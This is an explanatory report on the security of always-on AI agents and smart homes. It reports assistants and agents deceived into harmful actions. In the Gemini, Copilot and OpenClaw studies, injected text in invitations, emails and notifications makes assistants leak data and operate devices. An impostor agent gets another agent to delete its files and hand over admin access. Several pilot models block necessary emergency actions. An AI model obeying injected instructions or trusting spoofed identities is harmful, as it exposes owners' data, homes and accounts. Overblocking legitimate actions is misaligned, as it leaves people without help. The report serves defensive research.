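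The test home had two controllers, one open-source and one commercial. Its devices were the plug, a commercial smart bulb, and development boards acting as a light, a light switch and a lock. The researchers copied the plug and the three board-based devices. Each copy joined the network under the original's identity, sent falsified data that the controller accepted, and received the commands meant for the original. The researchers did not test a dedicated sensor, such as a smoke alarm or a door contact. Matter sensors use the same kind of credentials, so the result probably extends to them if an attacker can extract the keys.

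When the genuine device and the copy were both switched on, the controller seemed to choose between them at random and kept its choice until that device went offline. An attacker couldn't count on the copy being chosen, and if it was, the owner might notice that the real device had stopped responding and investigate. Nino and colleagues overcame this by also placing their own hardware between the controller and the device, where it could pass messages on or alter them. The average response time rose from 9.4 milliseconds to between 18 and 20, too small a change for a person to notice.

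The study does not establish how many products are vulnerable, because manufacturers protect their hardware to very different degrees. Encrypting the stored keys would improve security immediately. The researchers also propose tying each credential to physical characteristics of its chip, so that a copied key will not work on another chip, and requiring controllers and devices to prove periodically that they are genuine. In their experiments the certificates were valid for more than ten years, so a tenant's copy could easily remain valid after the tenant moves out.

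### An event forged inside the platform

An attacker may not need a device or its keys if the service that distributes the device's events accepts forged ones. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) showed that Samsung's SmartThings accepted forged events. At the time, SmartThings ran small apps in its cloud, and an app could subscribe to events such as "smoke detected". The researchers analysed 499 of these apps and 132 device handlers, the programs that represented physical devices on the platform.

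SmartThings did not restrict which apps could raise an event, and an app that received one could not verify its source. A malicious app could create an event with a real detector's identifiers and any content, and the platform would deliver it to every subscribed app as if the detector had sent it.

In one demonstration, the researchers' app raised a false carbon monoxide event. The app had no permission to use the siren, but an ordinary alarm app did and sounded it in response. In another, the researchers falsely changed the home's mode, a shared setting that other apps used to tell whether anyone was in. This stopped an app that switched lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied.

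Both attacks required the owner to install a malicious app. To find out how likely that was, Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 SmartThings users about an app that monitored battery levels. Seventeen were interested in installing it, and only three realised that it could send their door codes to a remote server. The sample was small and made up of enthusiasts, who presumably understood the system better than most owners.

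SmartThings responded that it had already made several updates and that its app approval process had kept customers from being affected. It has since retired the programming system those apps used, so the 2016 findings are now mainly of historical interest. Device identity has also improved, for example in Matter.

Shared settings are still hard to trust because services other than the sensors may be allowed to change them. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (2021) gives the example of an owner whose security camera turns off when she comes home. A burglar takes over a third-party service she has connected, perhaps one that controls a light switch, and uses it to set the home's status to "home". This turns off the camera, even though the burglar never had access to it. An agent that reads this status can't judge how reliable it is unless the platform records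 which program set it and on what basis.

### How one false event sets off a chain

Most home automation uses trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that", which the owner writes and the hub applies. *RESTRAIN* (Alam, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that unlocks the front door and opens a window when the temperature reaches 120°F (49°C). The rule is presumably meant for fires, but it responds to the reported temperature, so a false report of 120°F also unlocks the door.

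One rule's action can be another rule's trigger. Birnbach and colleagues describe a home that enters "home mode" when the front door opens, and that unlocks the back door in home mode. An attacker who controls the front-door sensor can report an opening that never happened:

false "front door opened" → home mode → back door unlocks

Only the first event in this chain is false. The home does enter home mode, and the back door does unlock. Every later message comes from a genuine device and correctly reports its state, so checking those messages one by one would reveal nothing wrong. An investigator has to trace the chain back to the front door and check whether it opened.

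A chain of rules can also make a seemingly harmless device a security risk. Few people would protect a kitchen light as carefully as a lock, but if a rule unlocks the back door when the light comes on, anyone who can control the light can get in. Owners who add rules over several years may create such a connection without noticing. An ambient agent can create connections that nobody wrote down, because it decides what to do each time an event arrives.

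Alam and colleagues propose a defence that learns when to block suspicious triggers by playing repeatedly against a simulated attacker. They tested it only in simulation and assumed that the hub and the sensors used for checking were trustworthy.

### Checking an event against its physical traces

Physical event verification checks a reported event against other sensors that should have detected its physical effects. A closing door, for example, moves air, shakes the wall and changes the light in the room. If the contact sensor reports that the door closed but no other sensor in the room registered a change, the report is probably false. This check can expose forgeries from compromised devices or malicious apps and catch ordinary faults.

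Birnbach and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Peeves, and tested it for two weeks in an office where four people were doing their normal work. They recorded 2,773 events of 22 types, such as a door opening or a fan starting, and installed 48 sensors to verify them. The sensors measured things such as vibration, air pressure, light, sound level and power use.

Peeves has to learn which sensors are useful for which event. For each type of event, it finds the stretch of time around the event in which each sensor responds most clearly. It then calculates simple statistics, such as the highest and average readings, relative to the readings just before. To measure how informative each statistic is, it uses relative mutual information:

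relative mutual information = (H(event) − H(event | statistic)) / H(event)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(event) is the uncertainty about whether the event happened, and H(event | statistic) is the uncertainty that remains once the statistic is known. A score of 100% means the statistic fully determines whether the event happened, and 0% means it gives no information about the event. Peeves keeps the statistics that score above 40% and trains a classifier on them to separate real events from moments when nothing happened.

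Some useful sensors were in unexpected places. An air-pressure sensor inside the fridge was very good at detecting that the office door had closed. Switching the ceiling light on or off caused a voltage spike in every power meter. A home may therefore be able to verify events with sensors bought for other purposes.

There are two kinds of error. Peeves can accept a forged event, or it can reject a real one. A stricter threshold catches more forgeries but rejects more real events. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds are equally common. Nine of the 22 event types had an equal error rate of zero. For 15 types, Peeves could catch about 99.9% of forgeries made at random times without rejecting any real event. The others varied widely:

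| Event | Equal error rate | Real events rejected when catching 99.9% of forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 0% | 0 of 179 |
| Light on | 0.02% | 0 of 25 |
| Window opened | 4.01% | 1 of 24 |
| Doorbell used | 15.06% | 15 of 27 |
| Window closed | 15.24% | 8 of 24 |
| Radiator off | 49.41% | 21 of 21 |

For the radiator, Peeves did little better than chance, probably because a radiator that turns off cools slowly and has little immediate effect on the room. A doorbell press also has few physical effects. The window results partly reflect how people behave, since opening a window by an inch produces different readings from opening it fully. Many event types had only 20 to 35 real examples in the test data, so one unusual event could change a rate by several percentage points.

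Birnbach and colleagues tested for forgeries at one-second intervals, so even with a 99.9% detection rate, a forgery would succeed in about 86 of the 86,400 seconds in a day. These seconds tend to come in bursts, when something else in the room produces similar readings, so the researchers also simulated an attacker who could see all the sensor data live and waited for a good moment. With Peeves set to catch 99% of randomly timed forgeries, this attacker succeeded 56% of the time with "fridge closed", after a median wait of 470 seconds. The attacker succeeded only 2% of the time with "door opened", because most of the evidence appears after the door has opened, when it is too late to time a forgery. A stricter threshold would have stopped the fridge attack, since Peeves could separate real and forged fridge events perfectly in the test data.

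Peeves assumes that the hub and the sensors used for checking can be trusted. It also checks only for reported events that didn't happen, not for real events that an attacker suppresses, such as a burglar opening a window without the owner receiving an alert. An Oxford follow-up, *Haunted house* (2022), addresses both limits using a test with the same 48 sensors and 22 event types. Its method could detect most suppression attempts for 11 of the 22 types without raising false alarms. A single classifier that used all the sensors was vulnerable to an attacker who can alter live sensor data at will, and the paper proposes a more secure design that combines the sensors' evidence differently.

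Physical event verification remains open to attack. In *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, Ozmen, Song and colleagues study how to evade these systems, which must account for the complicated ways that events in a home affect its sensors.

Peeves also used 48 sensors in one office and trained during a period without attacks. A typical home has fewer sensors, spread over several rooms, and its occupants move the furniture. An agent could still use a simple version of the idea by checking whether a motion sensor in the hall detected anyone after the front door reportedly opened.

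### When a language model replaces the rule

A fixed rule responds to a reading the same way every time, but a language model can compare the reading with whatever else is in its context. If one thermometer reports 49°C on a winter night while three others report 19°C, the model can flag a possible fault and message the owner before unlocking anything. A rule could make the same comparison, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

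Language models have not been especially good at spotting problems in smart-home data. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 samples, some normal and some with a simulated problem. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices, where the problem might be a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others were sequences of up to 4,732 changes, where the problem emerged over time, such as a tap left running. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 66.1% of the problems visible in a snapshot and 57.8% of those that depended on the sequence. Even when models noticed a problem, they often misidentified the cause.

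Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. The samples also represent faults and mistakes rather than forgeries designed to go unnoticed. A forger would choose an event that fits the household's routine, such as the front door opening at six in the evening, and a model would have no reason to suspect it. Better common sense would help a model catch clumsy forgeries, but detecting a plausible one requires independent evidence, such as the traces that Peeves looks for.

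A model also has to use the evidence it receives. In the experiments in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), models sided with what the user said over sensor readings, even though the readings were correct in every test. Numeric readings had almost no influence on the decision. The paper attributes this to the format, reasoning that a model with good reason to doubt the sensors should have doubted them in any format. If that explanation is right, a developer might get better decisions from an agent by having ordinary software compare the numbers and give the model the result in words.

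A fixed rule matches a device's identifier, but a language model also reads the other text in the event. This text can include the device's name, room and description, and people can usually edit at least some of it. A name can mislead the model about what the device is or carry an indirect prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) shows that injected text can make Gemini operate home devices, though that text arrived in a calendar invitation rather than a device event.

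A misleading device name doesn't always fool a language model. In one example from *What's on My Network?* (2025), a model recognised a Ring doorbell that was falsely labelled as another company's smart plug, because the rest of its network data pointed to Ring. But the model had several other fields to compare with the label, and the label made a false claim without giving an instruction. An agent that sees only a device's name and latest reading can't make that comparison.

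### Few tests with false sensor data

There is little direct evidence on how language-model agents respond to forged device events. *Agentic AI Security* describes systematic security testing of smart-home agents as underexplored, and later studies mostly examine related problems. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a detector for cases where untrusted content has misled a home agent into a harmful sequence of actions, such as disabling a siren and then unlocking a door. The detector monitors which tools the agent uses and in what order. Its design assumes that the devices themselves are trustworthy, so it doesn't address cases where an agent acts sensibly on a false reading.

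The closest test is probably a small pilot study by Zhang and colleagues, which examined whether models could distinguish real commands and emergencies from other events in a home. The researchers acted out and filmed 17 scenes. In 14, the right decision was not to act, for example when a television character gave an order or somebody held a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The other three required action, including one with a real fall. For each scene, the system could carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user.

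The models avoided most unsafe actions by rarely acting. A model that received only video made at most one mistake in the 14 scenes that required no action, but it also blocked all three necessary actions. Adding a speech transcript made it less safe, with four unsafe actions out of 14, because the transcripts were noisy. A smaller model that received the audio directly usually asked the user, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because 16 of its 17 decisions changed when the researchers repeated the test. None of the nine configurations raised the alert for the real fall.

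Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the most accurate configuration scored 82% by blocking every action. The study included only three scenes that required action, too few to establish how often models miss emergencies, and it used fairly small models. But it does show that a home agent can get a good safety score while being useless.

The researchers suggest using a sensitive fall detector to raise alarms and a model to filter out the false ones. They did not run any detectors, but assumed that a conventional one would have responded in all 17 scenes. In their tests, the video models blocked the alert for the real fall, so as filters they might have cancelled a genuine alarm. Including the fall sensor's signal in their input could have changed that result.

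## What happened when researchers sent assistants hostile emails, invitations and notifications?

Researchers have sent emails, calendar invitations and chat messages that made widely used assistants leak private data, operate home devices and report messages that nobody wrote. Most of the published work concerns Google's Gemini, and one well-known case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The researchers attacked the real products and told the makers, who have since fixed the flaws. All of these assistants worked on request, so the hostile text took effect only after a user had asked for something. An ambient agent doesn't wait for a request, so it matters what the user had to do in each attack.

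### Invitations and emails sent to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair presented the attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. An attacker needed the target's email address and a way to share something with them, usually an invitation or an email. The researchers needed only an ordinary computer and plain English. They attacked only their own accounts.

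Most demonstrations began with an invitation that had a hostile instruction in its title. Nothing happened when the invitation arrived. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini fetched the titles and the instruction entered its context. In many demonstrations, the harmful action came only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. The theft of email data and one version of the video attack started from an email's subject line instead.

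A calendar entry with a hostile title could lead Gemini to switch on a boiler, although its design should have limited the damage. A coordinating model received the user's request and handed parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and so on. Only the coordinator could start an agent, and the agents could not see each other's context. But the coordinator read whatever the calendar agent returned, including the hostile title, and it could then start any other agent, such as the one for home devices.

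The paper describes 14 scenarios, grouped here by result. The ratings are the researchers' own, first for Gemini as they found it and then with the mitigations they recommended.

| What the attack affected | Scenario | Risk as found | Estimated risk with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Gemini told the user | Abusive or frightening statements | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
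| | Disinformation saved in memory | Low | Very low |
| The calendar | Events deleted or added | Medium | Very low |
| The home | Windows opened | Critical | Medium |
| | Boiler switched on | High | Low |
| | Lights switched on or off | High | Low |
| The phone | File downloaded | Medium | Very low |
| | User's location revealed | High | Low |
| | User streamed on live video | Critical | Medium |
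| Private data | Meetings stolen | Very high | Medium |
| | Emails stolen | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

Some of these rows have more evidence behind them than others. The researchers did not build the worm, but argued that an attacker who could steal emails could also steal contacts and send those people the same message. They did not repeat the disinformation attack because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated it. For phishing, they pointed to their spam demonstration, in which Gemini gave the user a link the attacker had chosen. In the theft demonstrations, they captured six meeting titles and the subject line of an email.

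Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the window attack as rolling up the shutters on four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. That may explain why the researchers considered the loss of privacy worse than the risk of burglary. They rated the attack critical because somebody outside could photograph the occupants.

No scenario ran on all three products. Most ran on the mobile app, and attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. The study therefore doesn't show that every Gemini user was vulnerable to all 14 scenarios.

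### What the risk ratings measure

The researchers adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact level for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and the worst of the four counts. The likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

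By the paper's definitions, a typical scenario scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computer science graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (an email address), 3 for preparation (less than a day) and 2 for user interaction (something the user often asks). The average is 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the user also has to type in their details.

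A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a rating. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were rated high or above. The paper gives 73%, possibly because its table has two entries for the video attack, which would make the count 11 of 15.

The label "very likely" is misleading here because the six scores measure how little an attacker needs to attempt an attack, not how often attempts succeed. An attack that failed nine times out of ten would get the same rating as one that always worked. The paper reports no success rates. The average score also differs little between a chatbot and an ambient agent. An attack that needs no user would score 3 for interaction, which would raise the average from 2.5 to 2.67 and leave the rating at "very likely".

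The ratings with mitigations are also estimates, because Nassi and colleagues did not attack a version of Gemini with their recommended defences in place. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months to get past them. This assumption lowers the average rating to 1.17, or "unlikely".

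### Google's first round of fixes

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025 and met Google staff on 6 March. In its response, which the paper reproduces, Google lists three main changes. Gemini now asks for the user's approval before more kinds of risky operation, including device control. It is better at recognising suspicious links, and it uses a classifier to filter out hostile instructions. Google tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks along with many variations. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against live products.

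Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real-world prompt injection was "exceedingly rare". Wen also claimed that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their attacks had used email subjects or document titles, which that setting doesn't affect.

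Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that when a user asks Gemini about their emails or files, the classifier checks the retrieved items for malicious instructions. Gemini answers using only the items that the classifier doesn't flag, and gives no answer if all are flagged. Google also surrounds the retrieved text with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task. The user sees a notice when one of these defences is triggered.

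Another calendar attack appeared in January 2026. The security company Miggo found that an instruction in an invitation's description could get past the calendar's privacy controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The user again had to ask Gemini about their schedule, as Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports. Gemini then created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings. On many company calendars the attacker could read that event, according to a Miggo statement quoted in TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*. Because the data left through the calendar, a filter for suspicious links would not have detected the leak. Google has since mitigated this flaw as well.

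Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes a cycle in which Google reproduces each newly discovered attack, generates variants and retrains its classifiers on them. Fixed rules, such as limits on which tools may follow one another, are quicker to change than a model. Gavish says that training Gemini against such attacks has lowered their success rate, but gives no figures.

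### Notifications that Gemini read aloud

Yair, who leads security research at SafeBreach, had already found a way past some of the new defences in the month the first study appeared. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026, describes attacks that arrive in notifications. On Android, a feature called Utilities lets Gemini read a user's notifications aloud and reply to them. Yair found that Gemini could treat the text of a notification as an instruction.

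Any app that shows other people's messages in its notifications could therefore deliver an attack. SafeBreach names WhatsApp, Slack, SMS, Signal, Instagram and Messenger. The attacker did not need to put a malicious app on the phone, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the web and iPhone versions of Gemini were unaffected because they lack the feature.

The attacks began when the user asked Gemini to check their notifications. People mostly do this by voice when their hands are busy, such as while driving. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes the flaw as especially worrying for that reason.

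In an example from SafeBreach, Gemini told the user that a named colleague had asked them to upload research documents to a shared folder, although the colleague had made no such request. The attacker didn't need to know whom the user talked to, because Gemini could attribute the invented message to someone who really had written to the user. An attacker could therefore send the same attack to many people without researching each of them.

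Knowing which app and account a notification came from doesn't help here, because a driver hears only Gemini's version. Requiring approval for risky actions doesn't help either, because Gemini needs no approval to speak. SafeBreach considers a user "highly likely to comply" with such a message, which is plausible, but the study did not test this on people who were unaware of the attack.

Making Gemini act was harder. The first study's method now failed in every attempt, so Google's fix had worked against it. Yair then developed a new class of attack, Fake Context Alignment, in which the safety check and the user responded to different questions. The attack made Gemini operate connected windows, lights and a boiler through Google Home. It also made Gemini open web addresses, which could reveal the user's approximate location or start a download, and join a Zoom meeting and stream the user's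 video. For the Zoom demonstration, Yair had set up the test phone to reach a local server instead of a public website, so it did not test the whole attack over the internet.

Some of the effects outlasted the conversation. In one demonstration, Gemini saved in its long-term memory that the user's name was Danny. The first study's method had failed to change Gemini's long-term memory. This memory is tied to the user's account, so a false entry added through a phone can also affect Gemini on a computer or a smart speaker. In another demonstration, Gemini created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm.

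Yair reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the problem. Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install. Users can stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting Utilities in its settings or withdrawing the Android permission. The Hacker News and *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) both report no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

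The published accounts of the fix describe the classifier but not any change to the approval check. If Google left the check as it was, the protection depends on recognising the hostile text before Gemini acts on it. In an interview with Dark Reading that Jungco quotes, Yair advised distrusting everything from outside because "all external input is a potential instruction".

The study also casts some doubt on the first paper's estimates. Nassi and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would need heavy computing power and inside knowledge to get past a good set of defences. Yair, one of the three authors, got past Google's defences by trial and error, without inside knowledge of them. The estimates may still be right for the full set of defences the paper scored, since Google's set was different and Yair is not a typical attacker.

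### EchoLeak, an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. A single email from any address could make Copilot send an attacker anything in its context, including the chat history and company files it had retrieved (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its restrictions on links and images. The user did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack ran when they next asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was a very long time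 for such a repair and attributed part of the delay to the novelty of the problem, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. It also said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, which gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

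### How much the user had to do

| Case | Channel | What the user did | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* | Calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to Gemini | Asked about events, emails or files, and often sent one more reply | False or abusive statements, device control, live video, stolen data | More approvals, link checks and classifiers, described by Google in June 2025 |
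| Miggo's calendar attack | Calendar invitation to Gemini | Asked about their schedule | A summary of private meetings in an event the attacker could often read | Mitigated by January 2026 |
| SafeBreach | Messages that appear in Android notifications | Asked for their notifications, and for device actions also answered a question | False messages from contacts, device control, altered memory, a daily task | Better classifier, confirmed in November 2025 |
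| EchoLeak | Email to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked a question that led Copilot to the email | Data from Copilot's context sent to the attacker | Repaired on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 |

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, and Miggo said the target of its attack had not taken any action, but in both cases the user had asked the assistant an ordinary question. The companies meant that the user had not opened a suspicious message or followed a link, as security training usually warns against. Nassi and colleagues call their own attacks "1/2-click" because people check their meetings and emails several times a day anyway. This seems fairer, since the attacks required a question but an attacker could count on the user to ask it.

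These users also had some protection because the assistant didn't read the hostile text until they asked their question. Before then, the maker's filters or the user might still have removed it from the mailbox or calendar. Someone who never asked Gemini about notifications was safe from the notification attack, however many hostile messages arrived.

### When no user needs to ask

An ambient agent lacks that protection because an incoming event triggers it, instead of a user's question as in these studies. Nassi and colleagues warned in 2025 of attacks on software that automatically runs a language model on incoming data, such as Apple's notification summaries. Gavish also writes that prompt injection may be possible without user input.

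Yet some of these attacks would not carry over unchanged to always-on agents. Many of the Gemini demonstrations needed a second reply from the user, and the device actions in the notification study needed the user to answer a question. If the agent is working overnight, nobody is there to say "thanks" or "yes", so these attacks would have to wait for a reply, as they do with a chatbot.

The danger is therefore greatest for actions that an ambient agent may take alone. Makers commonly require approval for purchases, but an agent that had to ask before every calendar entry or saved note would be tiresome to use. Miggo's attack used one of these seemingly harmless actions, creating a calendar event. The harm came from what Gemini wrote in the event and who could read it. A permission to create events covers both a dentist's appointment and a summary of the owner's private meetings.

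The daily task in the notification study comes closest to a test of unattended operation. The attack in effect turned part of an on-request assistant into an ambient agent by giving Gemini a standing instruction to read the user's messages every evening. SafeBreach showed that Gemini would create the task, but did not report what happened when the task ran on later evenings.

These results don't give a success rate for the always-on products now on sale. The first study's Gemini ran on models such as 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, and Copilot used GPT-4, all of which are several generations old. The researchers did not test dots, Muse or Gemini Spark, which came out later with different models and safeguards. These newer agents may resist the old attacks well, but they also have more connected accounts and longer memories, so a successful attack could reach further than it did in 2025.

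## What have tests of self-hosted always-on agents shown?

Anyone can install OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, read the source code and experiment on a live copy, which outsiders can't do with dots, Muse or Gemini Spark. Researchers have used this access to test whether a stranger can pass as the owner and whether a message can cause harm days after it arrives, two dangers that are especially serious for an always-on agent. Both have happened in tests, but success rates vary enormously with the set-up.

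### A stranger using the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and had twenty AI researchers try to break them. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a memory made of text files and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also managed email accounts, and they could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own files, including their instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

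By default, a timer woke each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention. But the timers were unreliable, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The study is therefore better evidence of how these agents treat the people who contact them than of how they behave when left alone.

In the study's eighth case, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's.

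The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris", and this time Ash treated the researcher as Chris. Ash complied with requests to shut down, delete the files holding its memory, character and tool settings, and hand over administrative access.

Ash's suspicion was recorded only in the first channel's history, which wasn't in Ash's context when the second conversation began. Ash had no record there of which ID belonged to Chris or which had behaved suspiciously, so it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages.

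Shapira and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to write the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that every new conversation starts with it. This works on Discord, but an agent may also use services that offer no stable identifier. The model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's itself, and Ash could rewrite its own instructions. Comparing the IDs in ordinary software would avoid the last two problems.

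This single case shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does. The researchers were looking for failures, and they also report attempts that didn't succeed, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing.

### Who may talk to OpenClaw

OpenClaw's main protection against strangers is pairing, in which the owner approves particular accounts and the agent accepts direct messages only from those. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) explain in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* that direct messages from paired contacts can reach the main session, which has access to the owner's computer. Conversations in groups and public channels run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the computer. Under OpenClaw's own threat model, every incoming channel is untrusted except the owner's paired direct messages.

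If Chris's account had been the only paired one, messages from the impostor's private channel should never have reached Ash. But Ash was meant to talk to many people, as an agent in an office or a family would be. Pairing determines who may message the agent, but not how much the agent should trust each of them. Maloyan and Namiot include a paired but little-trusted contact among their possible attackers.

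The settings are also easy to get wrong. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. They found allowlists (lists of what or whom to permit) at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. An automatic audit can miss a mistake in these settings, because a rule can be valid and still not be what the owner meant. The main session also runs outside the sandbox by default, so anyone who reaches it can do a great deal of damage.

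### Approved names that anyone could take

An allowlist of senders protects the agent only if the software checks something that a sender can't change. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories (formal reports of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Just over half concerned either the layer that receives messages from chat services (119) or the gateway, which authenticates connections and routes messages to the right session (121).

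The paper looks more closely at 35 message-layer advisories, the number on record in February. They fall into three groups:

| Flaw | Advisories | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed allowlist | 13 | The software accepted a name that the sender could change |
| Unverified delivery | 10 | The software accepted incoming requests without checking that the chat service had sent them |
| Leak or injection | 12 | The connection exposed credentials or passed hostile content to the agent |

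On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, OpenClaw recognized approved users by either their permanent ID or their display name. If an owner had approved "alice", any other user could rename themselves "alice" and get through. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, so if an approved friend gave up theirs, a stranger could claim it and get through without the owner changing anything.

OpenClaw's automatic tests would not have caught these flaws. One test checked that matching by Telegram username worked, and it passed. The fix reversed that test, which now checks that a username is not enough. The developers also supplied a repair tool that replaces usernames in existing settings with permanent numbers.

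Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to developers writing a separate connector for each of 15 services as OpenClaw grew, with no shared code for checking identity. Many chose the readable name over the permanent ID. The advisories describe flaws rather than successful attacks, and OpenClaw received unusually close scrutiny, so the total doesn't show that it is less secure than closed-source products.

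Tests of running agents provide less evidence about impersonation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products built on it. The tests mostly measured whether an agent would carry out harmful computer tasks, such as scanning a network or collecting passwords. The overall attack success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw, and was 19% for OpenClaw. They list identity spoofing and routing errors as risks at one stage of an agent's work, but give no separate success rate for them.

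### What the model is told about the sender

Even when the software identifies the sender correctly, it may not pass that information to the model. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced what OpenClaw and three related systems include in the model's prompt. None of the four includes a permanent user ID or a list of the user's permissions. OpenClaw checks whether a message comes from the owner, but uses the result only to block certain tools for everyone else. This is deliberate, because its security policy assumes "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)". SecLawAI, another of the four, gives the model a Telegram chat number and the sender's first name. Ash evidently had access to Discord user IDs, so what the model receives may depend on the version and the chat service.

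Siu and colleagues then tested how much this information would help. They wrote 135 pairs of office tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in only one fact, such as whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider had written the document containing a request. The model was supposed to carry out the request in one task and refuse it in the other. When the ten models weren't given that fact, they carried out both requests in 55% of pairs.

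In the pairs where the correct response depended on who wrote a document, adding a label with the author's name and whether the system had verified them raised the share of fully correct pairs from 6% to 50%. The models became much better at refusing outsiders, but they still failed many legitimate requests, often because the material seemed sensitive. These models were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may use the labels better, though only if they receive them.

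### Messages that take effect later

Pairing keeps strangers out of the owner's private conversation with the agent, but what strangers write can still get in through the agent's memory. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both take in content from group chats, emails and web pages, and anything they save goes into the same stores that the owner's private sessions use. Maloyan and Namiot call the resulting threat a sleeper channel, in which content from an untrusted source arrives on one channel, persists, and later takes effect through another without further action by the attacker.

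The paper's taxonomy has two axes. The first is where the content persists: the current conversation, long-term memory, a skill (a set of instructions the agent saves for reuse), a file, or a scheduled job. The second is how far the effect is from the original message. The effect may appear in the same conversation, in a later one on the same channel, or on a different channel. It may also reach other people, such as the owner's contacts, or happen outside the agent altogether. The table shows which combinations researchers had already studied and where the paper adds a scenario.

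| Where it persists | Same conversation | Later, same channel | Different channel | Other people | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Studied before | Impossible | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Memory | Impossible | Studied before | New scenario | Not covered | Not covered |
| Skill | Impossible | Not covered | New scenario | Not covered | Not covered |
| File | Impossible | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | New scenario |
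| Scheduled job | Impossible | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | New scenario |

"Impossible" follows from the definitions. Content that exists only in one conversation can't affect a later one, for instance.

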